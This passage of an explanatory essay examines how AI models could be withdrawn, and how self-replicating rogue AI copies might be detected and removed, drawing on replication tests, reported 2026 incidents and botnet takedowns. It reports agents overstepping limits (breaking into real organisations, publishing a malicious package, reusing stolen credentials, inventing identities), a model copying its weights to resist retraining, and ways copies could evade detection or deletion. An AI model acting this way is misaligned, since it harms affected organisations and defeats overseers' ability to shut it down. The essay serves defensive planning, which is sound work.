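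The throttle does much more harm if the provider ignores what each request is for. The group would then get only about 800 of its 2,000 triage notes, while the model still prepared 2,000 bills. *L* is 60% in both cases. To avoid this, the hospital has to label its urgent requests in advance and the provider has to respect the labels. During its outage, AWS did something similar in Lambda, a service that runs small programs on demand, by holding back background jobs so that requests needing an immediate answer could go first.

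A throttled model is still running, though, and a rogue AI might do plenty of damage with 40% of its usual capacity. Throttling is better suited to a suspicion that staff are still investigating than to a confirmed emergency.

Switching to the older model keeps everything running, provided the hospital has already tested that model with its own records and software. Anthropic now does this for individual requests. Fable 5 returned with an improved classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests for dangerous cybersecurity work. If the classifier blocks a request, Opus 4.8 answers it instead. Customers lose one ability and keep the rest of the model, although Anthropic admits that the new classifier also blocks more harmless coding requests. This works only if the developer knows which ability is dangerous and can recognise attempts to use it, so it would be a poor way to deal with a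 model whose goals are unknown.

A full stop would leave the hospital with 133 hours of work a day to cover, or about 17 nursing shifts. It would have to find nurses for those shifts, and patients would wait longer. Late bills would do no harm on the first day, but after several weeks the hospital might have trouble paying its suppliers.

Preparation can reduce these losses considerably. The group could keep a contract with a second supplier for triage notes, have clerks handle scheduling by hand, and let billing wait. The provider could also withdraw the model in stages, cutting off billing immediately and triage an hour later, once the second supplier's model was working. That delay is acceptable if the model is misbehaving slowly. If it is spreading or attacking other systems, an hour may be far too long, and the hospital needs a fallback that is already running.

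Darren Guccione of Keeper Security recommends that organisations list where they use AI models in critical processes and which providers those processes rely on. Gary Barlet of Illumio advises them to avoid depending on a single provider where possible. Both men work for security companies that benefit from such concern, but the advice is sensible. Guccione also expects smaller companies to be hit harder, because they have less money to spend on a range of models.

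### When the fallback fails

Replacing a withdrawn model doesn't help if the replacement has the same fault. Anthropic found that Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could identify the same vulnerabilities as Fable 5, and that every model it tested could reproduce the code for exploiting one of them. Anthropic took this as evidence that the suspension was unnecessary. But if these abilities had justified withdrawing Fable 5, they would also have justified withdrawing the models that customers were falling back on.

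Something similar could happen with misalignment. An older model from the same developer may share the problem, which is why OpenAI also shut down models derived from its research model in July. Another company's model is safer but not fully independent, because companies use similar training data and methods.

Fallbacks can also share infrastructure with the systems they back up without anyone noticing. During the AWS outage, customers who kept copies of their databases in other regions could keep using them. AWS's support centre switched to another region as planned, but bad data from an account system then locked legitimate users out. Some customers worldwide could not log in to Redshift, an AWS data service, because it checked their identities in Northern Virginia. AWS also had to switch off one of its automatic fallbacks because it was removing healthy equipment from service.

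A second supplier may also run short of accelerators. If a widely used model is switched off, its customers will all turn to the same few competitors at once. A hospital would need a contract that reserves capacity for it, and would have to pay for that capacity even if it never used it.

Manual procedures depend on people who remember them. A nurse who has not written a triage note from scratch for three years will be slower and make more mistakes, and the hospital may have cut staff because the model saved time. The remedy is to practise, for instance by running each ward without the model for one shift a month. Many organisations seem far from doing this. In a survey of 459 security and compliance professionals by Kiteworks, a software company, 79% had no tested way to shut down an active agent in real time. These organisations have probably not tested working without the agent either.

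### Could dependence make shutdown politically impossible?

Dependence on AI could do harm beyond a single outage. Kulveit and colleagues (2025), as summarised by Chin and colleagues, describe a "gradual disempowerment" in which incentives could lead economies, cultures and states to drift away from what people want, until humans have no meaningful control over resources or influence over outcomes. No AI has to seize power for this to happen. A firm hands work to AI because its competitors have, and a government does so because it is cheaper. The people who used to do the work lose their jobs and, with them, their bargaining power.

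At that point the state, like individual firms, would depend on AI too heavily to let it fail. A government that collected taxes and paid pensions through AI systems would be reluctant to interrupt them. Each step towards dependence would have looked reasonable to whoever took it, so there might never be an obvious moment to object.

The Fable 5 suspension shows that, at least in June 2026, dependence on a model had not made it impossible to withdraw. Anthropic described Fable 5 as deployed to hundreds of millions of people, but the US government still got it switched off with an order that took effect immediately. The move had some support across party lines. According to the law firm Steptoe, Senator Mark Kelly, a Democrat, agreed with the Trump administration and called the models' reach into federal and financial systems very concerning.

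This episode supports only limited conclusions. Many outside experts criticised the order, and the government began relaxing it after two weeks. Anthropic had also resisted requests to withdraw Fable 5 voluntarily, according to a Politico report that Bove cites. The politics would have been quite different if hospitals had been turning patients away.

Campaigners for tighter controls on AI think that restrictions can be narrow enough to avoid the problem. ControlAI's *An AI 'Kill Switch'* claims that a cap on computing power would halt only the most dangerous work and leave 99% of useful AI development alone, though that figure is a campaign group's claim and shouldn't be taken as a measurement. *Can a technology really be stopped?*, from If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies, argues that a ban on advanced AI research needn't take away today's chatbots. Limits on future models don't contradict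 Papernot, who is talking about systems that people already use. If anything, his argument favours acting early, since a model is much easier to give up before people have built it into their work.

Jackson gives a reason why dependence may stop growing before shutdown is out of the question. He expects damaging AI accidents to become common, in which case firms that can withstand disruption will keep more of the benefits of AI than firms that can't. That would give firms a commercial reason to maintain fallbacks. This incentive is probably too weak by itself, because firms save money every month by cutting staff and backup contracts, while a serious shutdown may not come for years.

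The political difficulty also depends on how many models must be withdrawn. Withdrawing one while its competitors keep running looks manageable today, and Fable 5 is a fair precedent. If every model that shares a fault had to be withdrawn, the replacements would be unavailable too, and there is no precedent for that. Gradual disempowerment would then be a much more serious obstacle, because institutions would need staff who could do the work without any AI.

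## Could a rogue AI spread to other machines, and could its copies be found?

Anthropic could withdraw Fable 5 because the company could reach every copy. If a rogue AI had copied itself to machines outside its developer's control, someone would have to find those copies before stopping them. No model is publicly known to have copied itself this way outside a test. Whether one could depends on what a copy needs and whether it could get those things unnoticed.

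### What a copy needs

*The Rogue Replication Threat Model* (METR, 2024) set out the first full version of this scenario, treating AI agents that acquire resources and evade shutdown as a distinct kind of threat. A later account, *Highly Autonomous Cyber-Capable Agents* (Ee, Rosen and colleagues, 2026), describes AI systems that could attack well-defended networks for weeks or months without human supervision. People who deployed such a system on purpose could do part of the work themselves, such as setting up its machines or restoring it after a shutdown, while a rogue AI would have to do all of it without their help.

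To copy itself, an AI needs its model's weights. If the model is open-weight, an agent with an internet connection can download them. A closed model's weights are stored on the developer's servers, so the AI would have to get them past the developer's security. An agent that uses a closed model over the internet normally has no access to the weights.

The copy also needs suitable accelerators. It can rent them, which requires money and passing identity checks, or it can break into someone else's for free, though the owner may notice that the machines have slowed down.

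The work of keeping copies running gets less attention than it deserves. Software crashes, payment cards expire and owners reinstall their machines, so a population of copies will shrink unless some of them keep replacing what is lost. Sustaining a population for a year is much harder than making a copy that runs for one night, and the tests so far have been closer to the one-night case.

Ee and colleagues think loss of control is unlikely with the first systems of this kind, because a rogue one would have to sustain itself, stick to its own objectives and resist tampering. They roughly guess that such systems could become feasible in 2028–2030, assuming that models' abilities at software and hacking tasks double every seven or eight months. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) cites a newer METR estimate that the length of task agents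 can complete doubles roughly every four months, which would bring the date forward if that rate holds.

### Can models copy themselves?

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has tested whether AI models can copy themselves to other machines. *RepliBench*, by Black, Cooper Stickland and colleagues, splits this into obtaining resources, getting the model's weights out, installing them on new machines and persisting there. Models' success rates on AISI's simplified tasks rose from under 5% to over 60% in two years, according to Transformer's December 2025 article *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds*.

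That is a steep rise, but AISI says it has seen the improvement only in "controlled, simplified environments". Where possible, its testers simulate outside services such as payment companies and cloud providers, and a simulated cloud provider lacks a real one's fraud checks. They also test each step separately. AISI concludes that a model that fails any of the steps probably can't replicate, but it doesn't claim that a model that passes them all could complete the whole process.

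In May 2026, Air and colleagues at Palisade Research, an AI safety group in Berkeley, combined the steps by telling models to break into a server and set up a working copy of a model there. Qwen3.6-27B, an open-weight Chinese model with 27 billion parameters, produced a working copy of itself in 33% of the runs in which it didn't refuse. A larger Qwen model succeeded in 19%.

Claude Opus 4.6 did much better, succeeding in 81% of runs, and GPT-5.4 succeeded in 33%. But neither had access to its own weights, so both copied Qwen's. Their results are therefore evidence only of skill at installing a model on a hacked machine. That skill is improving quickly. Claude Opus 4, released nine months before Opus 4.6, succeeded in only 6% of runs.

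In a longer test outside the laboratory, the researchers gave Qwen3.6-27B a single prompt on a machine in Canada. It copied itself to a server in the United States, from there to Finland, and from Finland to India, in 2 hours and 41 minutes and with no further human help. The servers were in real data centres, but the researchers had set them up and made them vulnerable for the test.

In a more controlled version of the chain, the larger Qwen model succeeded in 19% of attempts at the first server, 9% at the second and 6% at the third. If every copy had only one attempt, about one chain in a thousand would succeed at all three servers. But a real copy could keep trying, and with a 6% chance each time, it would need about 17 attempts on average to make one new copy. The population would grow if copies typically survived long enough to make more than one new copy.

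In Futurism's *Researchers Alarmed by AI That Can Self-Replicate Into Another Machine*, Jamieson O'Reilly, a specialist in offensive cybersecurity, compared such test environments to "soft jelly". He expected much less frightening results in a company with even a medium level of monitoring. Air and colleagues concede much of this. Their servers had no defensive layers, held login details where real applications rarely leave them, and already had suitable accelerators. The prompt also told the agent which server to attack. Outside the test, the agent would have to find one itself, and the researchers think this is probably the main bottleneck.

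In October 2026, Anthropic ran a similar test in which an agent had to spread across a simulated network of eight cheap household devices (Nolan 2026, *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices*). Of the open-weight models that Anthropic tested, only GLM-5.2 completed every step, and it reached all eight devices in four of five trials. No model copied itself in this test. GLM-5.2 has 744 billion parameters and was far too big for the devices, so it ran on a separate server and installed a much smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, on each of them (Tom's Hardware, *Anthropic warns of self-replicating AI worm threat that doesn't need data centers*).

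Gregory Kurtzer, the founder of the Rocky Linux operating system, complained that the experiment was "engineered to succeed". The researchers' own software launched the agents, the agents had instructions to spread, and the target devices didn't require a login. Kurtzer is right that the experiment did not demonstrate a small model spreading by itself, but Anthropic's researchers don't claim that it did. They project that small models could match GLM-5.2 by the end of 2026 if they keep improving at the historical rate. Even then, matching it on eight unprotected simulated devices would be some way short of surviving on real ones.

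In all these tests, people told the models to spread. According to Air and colleagues, AISI has reported no spontaneous attempts at self-replication in its evaluations. Air and colleagues also cite earlier experiments in which models tried to copy themselves under pressure. In one, researchers trained Claude 3 Opus on documents indicating that it would be retrained to comply with harmful requests. It then copied out what appeared to be its own weights in 35% to 80% of trials, compared with 0.5% in a control condition. An artificial set-up can therefore produce the behaviour, but these results are weak evidence of how often it would arise in ordinary use.

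Developers have given replication less weight in their safety rules. Anthropic no longer lists it among the capabilities that trigger its stricter "ASL-3" safeguards, and OpenAI has moved it to a research category that doesn't delay releases. METR also gave a specific replication threshold lower priority and chose to focus on general autonomy, according to PulseAugur's automated summary, *METR researchers warn rogue AI agents could multiply and acquire resources*. One argument for this is that a model that can adapt and work independently for weeks could probably learn to copy itself too. But a bad replication result would now delay a release in fewer cases.

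### What happened in July 2026

The incidents of July 2026 are better evidence of how agents behave on the real internet. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reviews 141,006 test runs. In six of them, Claude models broke into the real systems of three organisations. The prompt said the models were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had left them connected.

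In one incident, Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on a public registry. The package was online for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems, one of which belonged to a security company. It sent back that company's credentials, and Mythos 5 used them to get further into the company's infrastructure. Only this small program ran on the 15 systems. The model's weights stayed where they were, and Anthropic states that Claude did not exfiltrate itself in any of the three incidents.

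The case also gives some idea of how hard it is for an AI to obtain resources. Mythos 5 needed an email address to open an account on the registry, and a phone number to get the email address. It couldn't find a free number, and then tried several ways of getting money to buy one, all of which failed. Identity checks and lack of money slowed it down only until it found an email provider that didn't require a phone number.

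However, the incidents weaken O'Reilly's objection about soft targets. The models got into real organisations using basic techniques such as exploiting weak passwords, and neither of the two organisations Anthropic had reached had noticed. Many real networks are evidently easy to break into as well, but a model still can't replicate on them unless the machines it gets into can run it.

The incident that AISI contained on July 28 came from a single cybersecurity challenge, which AISI had run 122 times with seven models. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet in 10 of those runs, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol. AISI had deliberately allowed internet access, and according to OpenAI, nobody had explicitly told the agents how they could and could not use it. The agent behind the malicious code change also invented several identities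 to persuade the project's maintainer to accept it, but the maintainer refused.

An agent also left accounts and instructions on GitHub, which later agents found and reused. Later agents can therefore continue an earlier agent's work even if no weights are copied. The agents did not break out of AISI's sandboxes, as Scientific American also notes, and AISI reports no attempt at self-copying. The attack on Hugging Face was similar, because the agents ran in OpenAI's own evaluations throughout.

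| Test or incident | Unauthorised action? | Did a model copy its own weights? |
|---|---|---|
| RepliBench (Black and colleagues) | No | No, it tests the steps separately |
| Palisade, May 2026 (Air and colleagues) | No, the models had instructions to do it | Yes, three Qwen models did; Claude and GPT copied Qwen |
| Claude evaluations, disclosed July 2026 (Anthropic) | Yes, against three organisations | No |
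| 122 cyber runs, July 2026 (AISI) | Yes, 19 actions in 10 runs | None reported |
| Simulated devices, October 2026 (Tom's Hardware) | No | No, GLM-5.2 installed a smaller model |

So there are real cases of unauthorised action and real cases of self-copying, but no public case of both at once.

### How many chips a copy takes

If a model has one trillion parameters and each takes up 8 bits, or one byte, its weights take up about one terabyte, or 1,000 gigabytes. A common type of data-centre accelerator has 80 gigabytes of memory, so one copy of the model needs at least 13 accelerators. In practice it needs more, because the model also has to store the text it is working on. Nolan reports that some frontier models may have more than five trillion parameters, which would mean at least 63 accelerators per copy.

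This favours defenders because few places have 13 accelerators with fast connections between them, which leaves fewer places to search. The accelerators are also expensive to rent. Air and colleagues put the rent for two H100s, which are accelerators of this type, at $5 to $8 an hour. At that rate, 13 would cost roughly $23,000 to $37,000 a month, which the AI would have to earn or steal for each copy.

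Moving the file is also conspicuous. Sending one terabyte takes more than two hours at one gigabit per second, and more than four days over a home connection that uploads at 20 megabits per second. O'Reilly thought that moving even 100 gigabytes in a company network would attract far too much attention for a skilled attacker.

Jeffrey Ladish, who directs Palisade, takes the opposite view. He warned that AI is rapidly approaching the point where nobody could shut down a rogue system, because it could copy itself to thousands of computers around the world. His warning looks too strong for the largest models. A thousand copies of the trillion-parameter model would occupy 13,000 accelerators, and the owners of that many expensive chips would probably notice that they couldn't use them.

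Ladish's warning is much more plausible for small models. Qwen3.6-27B fits on a single accelerator that rents for $1 to $2 an hour, and Air and colleagues say it can run on high-end consumer hardware. Storing each parameter in fewer bits also reduces the hardware required, usually with some loss of quality. At 4 bits, the trillion-parameter model would need seven accelerators instead of 13. Small models also keep getting better, so the minimum size of a capable rogue AI is falling.

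A large rogue model could also install a small one and give it instructions, much as GLM-5.2 did. That would solve the hardware problem, but the small model would be worse at the work. It might not pursue the same goals either, even with the same instructions, because a model's goals depend on its weights. The rogue AI could train the small model to imitate it, but that takes computing power too.

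Pooling weak machines is another way around the memory limit. Anthropic split a 26-billion-parameter model across 15 Android TV boxes costing about $55 each, and it ran at 0.39 tokens per second, or about one word every three or four seconds. volny.centrum.cz's *Umělá inteligence jako domácí virus*, a Czech report on the same research, adds that a small model took 28 to 51 hours to get a model working on new hardware, and a larger one took 71 to 150 hours.

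The Czech report also gives Anthropic's estimate for a replicator that took over a much larger pool of devices, as many as Kimwolf, a large existing botnet (a network of hacked devices). Those devices could hold about 133,000 copies of a model, but their combined computing power would be at most that of about 40 H100s. One copy of the trillion-parameter model needs 13 such chips, so the entire botnet would have roughly the computing power of three copies. The rogue AI would be slow and not very intelligent, but finding all of it would be very hard. Anthropic's researchers, quoted in NDTV's *Could AI Infect Your Smart TV?*, expect a replicator of this kind to double in days and want defenders to prepare for a world in which such programs "are here to stay".

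### Where to look

In *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025) describe an optimistic case in which a rogue AI has spread to only a few data centres, which authorities can easily find and shut off. In their pessimistic case, many copies run on home computers or a botnet. They warn that finding a rogue AI could be "very difficult or effectively impossible".

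Cloud providers are the best place to start, since they have suitable machines and know something about who is using them. Barnett and colleagues suggest strict identity checks for cloud customers, and for online banking and freelance work, which an AI might use to earn money. These checks would make it harder to open an account under a false name, but they would do little about a stolen account, because its real owner has already passed the check.

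Billing records can help reveal rogue copies running in cloud accounts. A small firm whose monthly cloud bill jumps by $30,000 will presumably complain, and the provider can then look at what the firm's machines are doing. An AI company with thousands of accelerators might overlook the same amount for months. So a rogue copy would be safest in the account of a customer that already does a lot of legitimate AI work.

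Power records have a similar weakness. An H100 draws up to 700 watts, so 13 of them can use about 9 kilowatts, more than several ordinary homes combined. That would stand out on a home electricity meter, but it is less than 0.02% of what a 50-megawatt data centre uses. A power meter also cannot distinguish a rogue model from any other program that keeps the chips busy.

Network traffic is more informative, especially while the weights are being transferred. Air and colleagues list large file transfers, network scanning, new model-serving software and unusual use of accelerators as signs of replication, but most of these are routine in companies that work with AI. The agents in their tests also transferred and installed the weights in different ways, so investigators couldn't rely on one pattern. After the transfer, a copy with its own weights doesn't need to contact a model provider and can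 run with very little traffic.

An AI could also copy itself much faster than companies usually detect intrusions. Copying took 30 to 60 minutes in the Palisade tests, whereas Air and colleagues cite a median of 10 days for a company to detect an intrusion. If each copy made another every hour and never ran out of vulnerable servers, one copy would become more than 1,000 in 10 hours. In practice, the copies would run out of servers, because few on the open internet have suitable accelerators. Still, if detection took the usual time, investigators would probably have many copies to find.

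Investigators could also work backwards from what the AI does. If it attacks a company or sends messages, its internet address may lead them to the machine it runs on. But an AI can route its traffic through other machines, as the agent in AISI's test did using Tor. Software that recognises AI-written text might show that a model was involved, but investigators would still have to trace the machine.

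Investigators could use a registry of AI chips to find which buildings to check, but it wouldn't show what the chips were running. Barnett and colleagues see no technical obstacle to tracking shipments through manufacturers and distributors, but they consider the monitoring of consumer hardware much less developed. No cloud provider checks who is using a private server room, and a gaming computer at home has no security team. Internet providers can spot unusual traffic from an infected home, but in most countries, for good reasons, nobody has the authority to inspect what every home computer is running.

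### Too many alarms

Even when investigators can test every machine, copies of a rogue AI are hard to find if few machines are running them. Suppose 100 out of 1,000,000 servers are running a rogue AI, and a test catches 99% of those servers but wrongly flags 1% of the others. The test will flag 99 servers that are running the AI and 9,999 that aren't, so fewer than one in a hundred flagged servers will be running it.

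Shutting down every flagged server would stop 99% of the copies (*R* = 0.99) and take down only 1% of legitimate service (*L* = 0.01). But it would take 9,999 legitimate servers offline to stop 99 rogue ones, and some of the legitimate servers might belong to hospitals.

A second test with the same accuracy removes most of the false alarms if its mistakes are independent of the first test's. Investigators apply it only to the 10,098 flagged servers. It confirms about 98 of the 99 rogue ones and wrongly confirms 1% of the 9,999 innocent ones, or about 100. Roughly half the remaining alarms are real, and *L* has fallen to 0.01%. A third independent test would leave about 97 rogue servers and one innocent one.

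But it is hard to make the tests independent. Suppose the first test looks for heavy use of accelerators and the second for large file transfers. A company that legitimately runs AI models will tend to trigger both. If half of the 9,999 false alarms come from such companies and the second test flags all of those again, about 5,050 legitimate servers remain alongside the 98 rogue ones, so only about 2% of the remaining alarms are real. A better follow-up to a traffic test would be something quite different, such as phoning the customer to ask what the server is doing.

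Investigators can also narrow the search beforehand by ruling out machines that can't run the model. If the rogue model is too large for ordinary servers and only 50,000 of the million machines have suitable accelerators, the first test produces about 499 false alarms instead of 9,999, and one alarm in six is real. This is perhaps the main way a model's size helps defenders, but the advantage disappears as capable models shrink.

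The 99% figure is also optimistic, because it assumes the test's designers know what a rogue copy looks like. A copy that hides its activity could be much harder to catch than the examples they used. Even two tests that work as well as claimed would miss about two of the 100 rogue servers, and in a real search nobody would know those two had been missed.

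## Can copies be removed one by one, and how would anyone know they were gone?

Defenders who find a machine running a rogue AI still have to remove the AI, and the machine usually belongs to somebody who needs it for other work. There is no publicly known case of anyone having to clear an AI off other people's computers. The closest precedents are worms and botnets, which researchers and police have removed from large numbers of machines whose owners mostly never noticed. These programs are far simpler than an AI model. A method that fails against them will probably also fail against a capable rogue AI, but a method that works against them will work against the AI only if it has the same weaknesses.

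### Taking over the address

Many malicious programs regularly contact a server for instructions. If defenders gain control of the address such a program contacts, the infected machines connect to the defenders' server instead. Security researchers call this a sinkhole. The machines stay infected, but the program's operators can no longer direct them, and the defenders can see the internet address of each machine that connects.

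The largest test of this method was Conficker, a worm that appeared in November 2008. By some estimates, it infected 15 million computers at its peak (Schwartz, 2011, *Conficker Group Offers Roadmap For Stopping Worm*). Every day it generated a new list of domain names and tried to contact them, so there was no fixed address to seize. Defenders had to block every name on the list, because the worm's author could regain control by registering just one. The Conficker Working Group, a coalition, did this with the help of domain registries around the world and ICANN, the body that coordinates the internet's domain names. ICANN (2010) describes a containment effort lasting nearly a year.

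The blocking worked in that the botnet's author never got to use it for wider damage. The Rendon Group's *Conficker Working Group* (2011), a review funded by the US Department of Homeland Security, lists this as the coalition's greatest achievement. The coalition's greatest failure was that it never fully cleaned the infected machines, though according to SecurityWeek, the review says that goal may have been unrealistic.

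The sinkhole kept recording which machines contacted it, so researchers could measure how quickly the infections disappeared. *Post-Mortem of a Zombie* (Asghari, Ciere and van Eeten, 2015) reports that nearly a million machines were still infected after six years, although the attackers had abandoned the botnet. National centres for helping people clean their computers had made no visible difference. In the median country, the number of infected machines fell by 37% a year, according to a passage of the paper quoted in the forum thread *vintage botnets* (pewpewpew, 2015). At that rate, the number halves every 18 months, and removing 99% takes about ten years.

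Containment may have slowed the cleaning. Asghari and colleagues suggest that some internet providers saw the neutralised botnet as too small a threat to be worth the effort. But a machine whose owner has ignored one infection for six years is likely to have others. The Register (2015) reported that about 284,000 of the machines still infected also carried GameOver Zeus, a separate botnet program.

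### Sending an uninstall command

Defenders who control the address that copies contact can sometimes do more than record those contacts. PlugX is spying software that the FBI attributes to hackers paid by the Chinese government. One variant copies itself onto USB drives and contacts a single address written into its code. The hackers had stopped using that address by September 2023, and researchers at the French security company Sekoia took it over for $7.

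Over the next six months, 2.5 million different internet addresses in more than 170 countries contacted them, but only 90,000 to 100,000 did so on any one day (Aimé and Meslay, 2024, *Unplugging PlugX*). Neither figure is a count of infected computers. Internet providers often give the same computer a new address, which inflates the larger number, and several computers in an office can share one address, which lowers both.

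PlugX also had a built-in command to delete itself. Its encryption was weak enough for the researchers to imitate the original server, and they found that the same reply would remove PlugX from any infected computer that contacted the server. French police then worked with the FBI to send that reply. According to the FBI's *Affidavit in Support of an Application*, from December 2024, the server requested each infected machine's address and sent the delete command only to machines in the United States.

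US rules allow a single judge to authorise remote searches of hacked computers across the country if they are in at least five court districts. The FBI obtained nine successive warrants between August 2024 and January 2025 and deleted PlugX from about 4,258 computers and networks, according to the Justice Department. At least 45,000 American addresses had contacted the server since September 2023, so the number cleaned was about 9% of the addresses seen. The share of infected computers cleaned was probably higher, by an unknown amount, because one computer can appear under many addresses. In December 2024 the FBI still believed that many American computers were infected. The delete command could reach only computers that contacted the server while a warrant was in force.

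Elsewhere the difficulty was more often legal than technical. Infosecurity Magazine's *Global Campaign Targets PlugX Malware with Innovative Portal* reports that 34 countries asked for the records of infected addresses and 22 were interested in active cleaning, but only ten went ahead. They sent 59,475 deletion messages to 5,539 addresses, nearly 11 each. Some addresses probably had many computers behind them, and others may have belonged to computers that were reinfected from a USB drive.

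The FBI tested the delete command beforehand and found that it left legitimate files and functions alone, so *L*, the share of legitimate service lost, was close to zero. No other way of stopping a program on other people's machines is likely to do better. However, the command couldn't clean the USB drives. Aimé and Meslay wrote a more thorough program that also cleaned any infected drive plugged in at the time, but it interfered more with the owner's property, moving folders and deleting some files. Most of the countries taking part chose the simpler command.

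### A botnet that came back

Emotet's botnet was larger, and police came closer to removing all of it. The malware spread through email attachments and installed other malicious software, including ransomware, on the computers it infected. It disabled one North Carolina school district's network for about two weeks and cost more than $1.4 million.

In January 2021, police in several countries took over some of the servers used by the Emotet malware. *Application for a Warrant by Telephone or Other Reliable Electronic Means* (Newman, 2021), an FBI agent's sworn statement, reports that they found about 1.6 million addresses of computers that appeared to have been infected since April 2020, more than 45,000 of them in the United States. Infected computers checked in about every 15 minutes and downloaded updates automatically. The police replaced the next update with their own file, which changed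 the encryption keys and pointed the computers to police servers.

Delivery of the file was slower than the 15-minute schedule would suggest. Between January 26 and February 19, only about 2,000 American computers received it, and thousands of other recently infected computers did not. Newman says a computer had to be on and trying to reach the particular server that held the file. Many of the others may have been switched off or already cleaned.

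The police had also set their update to uninstall Emotet on April 25. SecurityWeek's *Uninstall Command Completes Emotet Botnet Cleanup Operation* reports that this cleaned roughly one million computers. That is a press figure, not an official count, but it makes this one of the largest selective removals on record. The Record's *Emotet botnet returns after law enforcement mass-uninstall operation* says the removal effectively wiped out the botnet.

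The removal of Emotet lasted less than seven months. *Emotet Returns* (Duncan, 2021) reports emails from a revived botnet on November 15. *Emotet malware is back and rebuilding its botnet via TrickBot* (HKCERT, 2021) explains that Emotet's operators were rebuilding it through TrickBot, another botnet, which installed Emotet on machines it already controlled. Emotet used to install TrickBot on its victims' computers, and the January police file deliberately left such additional malware in place. So some computers may have caught Emotet again through a program that Emotet had put there. The police had good reason to delete only one program, because every extra deletion on a stranger's computer needs testing and legal authority. But after they removed the running copies, people still had the code and could use TrickBot to get it back onto the machines.

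The operation also required a lot of cooperation. Emotet's distribution servers were typically hacked websites whose owners seemed unaware of the hack. According to the Justice Department's *Emotet Botnet Disrupted in International Cyber Operation*, the FBI notified more than 20 American hosting companies and authorities in more than 50 countries.

### Closing the way in

Removing a program doesn't repair the flaw that let it in. On October 23, 2008, Microsoft released a patch for a flaw that the Conficker worm began exploiting about a month later. Computers that installed updates automatically were safe from that method of attack, but millions of others were not. The Honeynet Project, a group of security researchers, heard from organisations whose cleaned machines were infected again after a restart. It built one tool to remove the worm from memory while the computer's services kept running,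 and another to make the computer immune to it.

Patching alone keeps new copies out but leaves existing infections in place. Defenders need to patch machines and remove existing copies, and they need the owners' help to do it, which is why the most neglected computers stay infected longest. Asghari and colleagues found that differences in the use of unlicensed software explained part of the difference in infection between countries, probably because pirated copies of Windows often miss updates. A self-spreading program could patch machines without their owners' help, but it would bring its own risks.

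One patch was so useful against Conficker because the worm could use only the exploits its author had included. An AI that can find new flaws would need only one unpatched flaw. The agents that OpenAI set to attack its own research environments in September 2026 found several such flaws.

### What a rogue AI might lack

The successful removals relied on infected machines contacting an address that defenders could take over, on code that didn't change during the operation, and on copies similar enough for one command to work on all of them. PlugX also had a built-in uninstaller.

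A rogue AI wouldn't need a fixed address. Copies that hold their own weights can work without contacting anyone, and those that do communicate can agree on a new channel when they lose the old one. The botnet Mozi, whose infected household devices passed instructions among themselves, shows how much harder removal is without a central server. In late 2023 somebody sent out an update that shut most of it down, and many observers called this a complete takedown. But more than two years later, devices were still communicating over Mozi's network and spreading the malware.

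An AI may also respond to the removal while it is happening. The FBI asked the court to keep the PlugX warrant secret because publicity could have let the hackers change the program. Secrecy was enough against PlugX, which did nothing unless people gave it new instructions. But a rogue AI might notice its copies disappearing and alter the rest within hours. Four months of rolling warrants would then be too slow, and defenders would have to remove nearly all the copies at about the same time.

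Commanding the copies to delete themselves might not work either. The PlugX malware deletes itself whenever it receives a correctly formatted delete command, but an AI agent could read such a command, conclude that it came from an opponent and ignore it.

Some of the old weaknesses could remain. Copies that work together need a way to share information, like the message board that connected about 1,200 of OpenAI's agents in July, and anyone who controlled it could use it to find the copies. Copies that call a model over the internet depend on its provider. A model's weights are a large file, which an AI can't change as easily as a worm's author can change an address. A cloud provider could search its customers' storage for the file's fingerprint, a short code computed from its contents. This would find exact copies but miss any that the AI had compressed, retrained or encrypted. A rogue AI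 might therefore be about as easy to remove as Emotet if it were clumsy, and much harder if it were careful.

### How fast the survivors grow back

Incomplete removal is a bigger problem with a program that copies itself than with one that doesn't. Suppose a rogue AI has *N* running copies and defenders remove a fraction *f* of them all at once. That leaves (1 − *f*)*N* copies. If these double every *T* days, then after *t* days there are (1 − *f*)*N* × 2^(*t*/*T*). Setting this equal to *N* gives the time until the old number returns:

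*t* = *T* × log₂(1/(1 − *f*))

| Share removed | Doublings to recover | If copies double every day | If they double every week | If they double every 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 3.3 | 3 days | 23 days | 100 days |
| 99% | 6.6 | 7 days | 47 days | 199 days |
| 99.9% | 10.0 | 10 days | 70 days | 299 days |
| 99.99% | 13.3 | 13 days | 93 days | 399 days |

With each further row, defenders must miss only a tenth as many copies, but they gain only the time of another 3.3 doublings. The speed of copying matters more, so removing 90% of an AI that doubles monthly gains more time than removing 99.99% of one that doubles weekly. Anthropic's researchers expected a replicator on household devices to double in days. At three days per doubling, removing 99% of the copies would gain about 20 days.

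Only removing every copy avoids this problem, and that is difficult even with excellent tools. If each of 1,000 copies has an independent 99.9% chance of being removed, the chance of removing them all is 0.999^1000, or about 37%. At 99.99% per copy, it rises to about 90%.

Defenders who can't remove every copy at once can still win by removing copies faster than new ones appear. If the copies double every *T* days when nobody interferes, defenders have to remove more than half of them in every period of *T* days. This means the average copy must make fewer than one new copy before defenders remove it. Conficker's clean-up rate would be far too slow, because a population cleaned at that rate shrinks only if it takes more than 18 months to double.

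The model is crude and in some respects too pessimistic. Copies eventually run short of machines that can hold them, and patching slows their growth before that. When few copies remain, they can also die out by chance. If copies reproduce at a steady rate twice as fast as defenders remove them, a single survivor's line has an even chance of dying out before it establishes a new population. With ten survivors, the chance that all their lines die out is about 0.1%.

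In other respects, the formula overstates how well defenders will do. The surviving copies are the ones the search method was worst at finding, so using it again will probably catch a smaller share of them. The formula also counts only running copies, but Emotet could have returned even if no running copy had survived.

### Copies that are only waiting

The regrowth formula assumes that surviving copies are free to spread, and containment stops them only while it lasts. If containment involves cutting power to a building, a server set to restart its programs after an outage will restart a rogue copy too. This is why Gruetzemacher wants neutralisation finished before anyone lifts containment. Otherwise, he argues, lifting it "essentially resets the clock to the pre-containment conditions".

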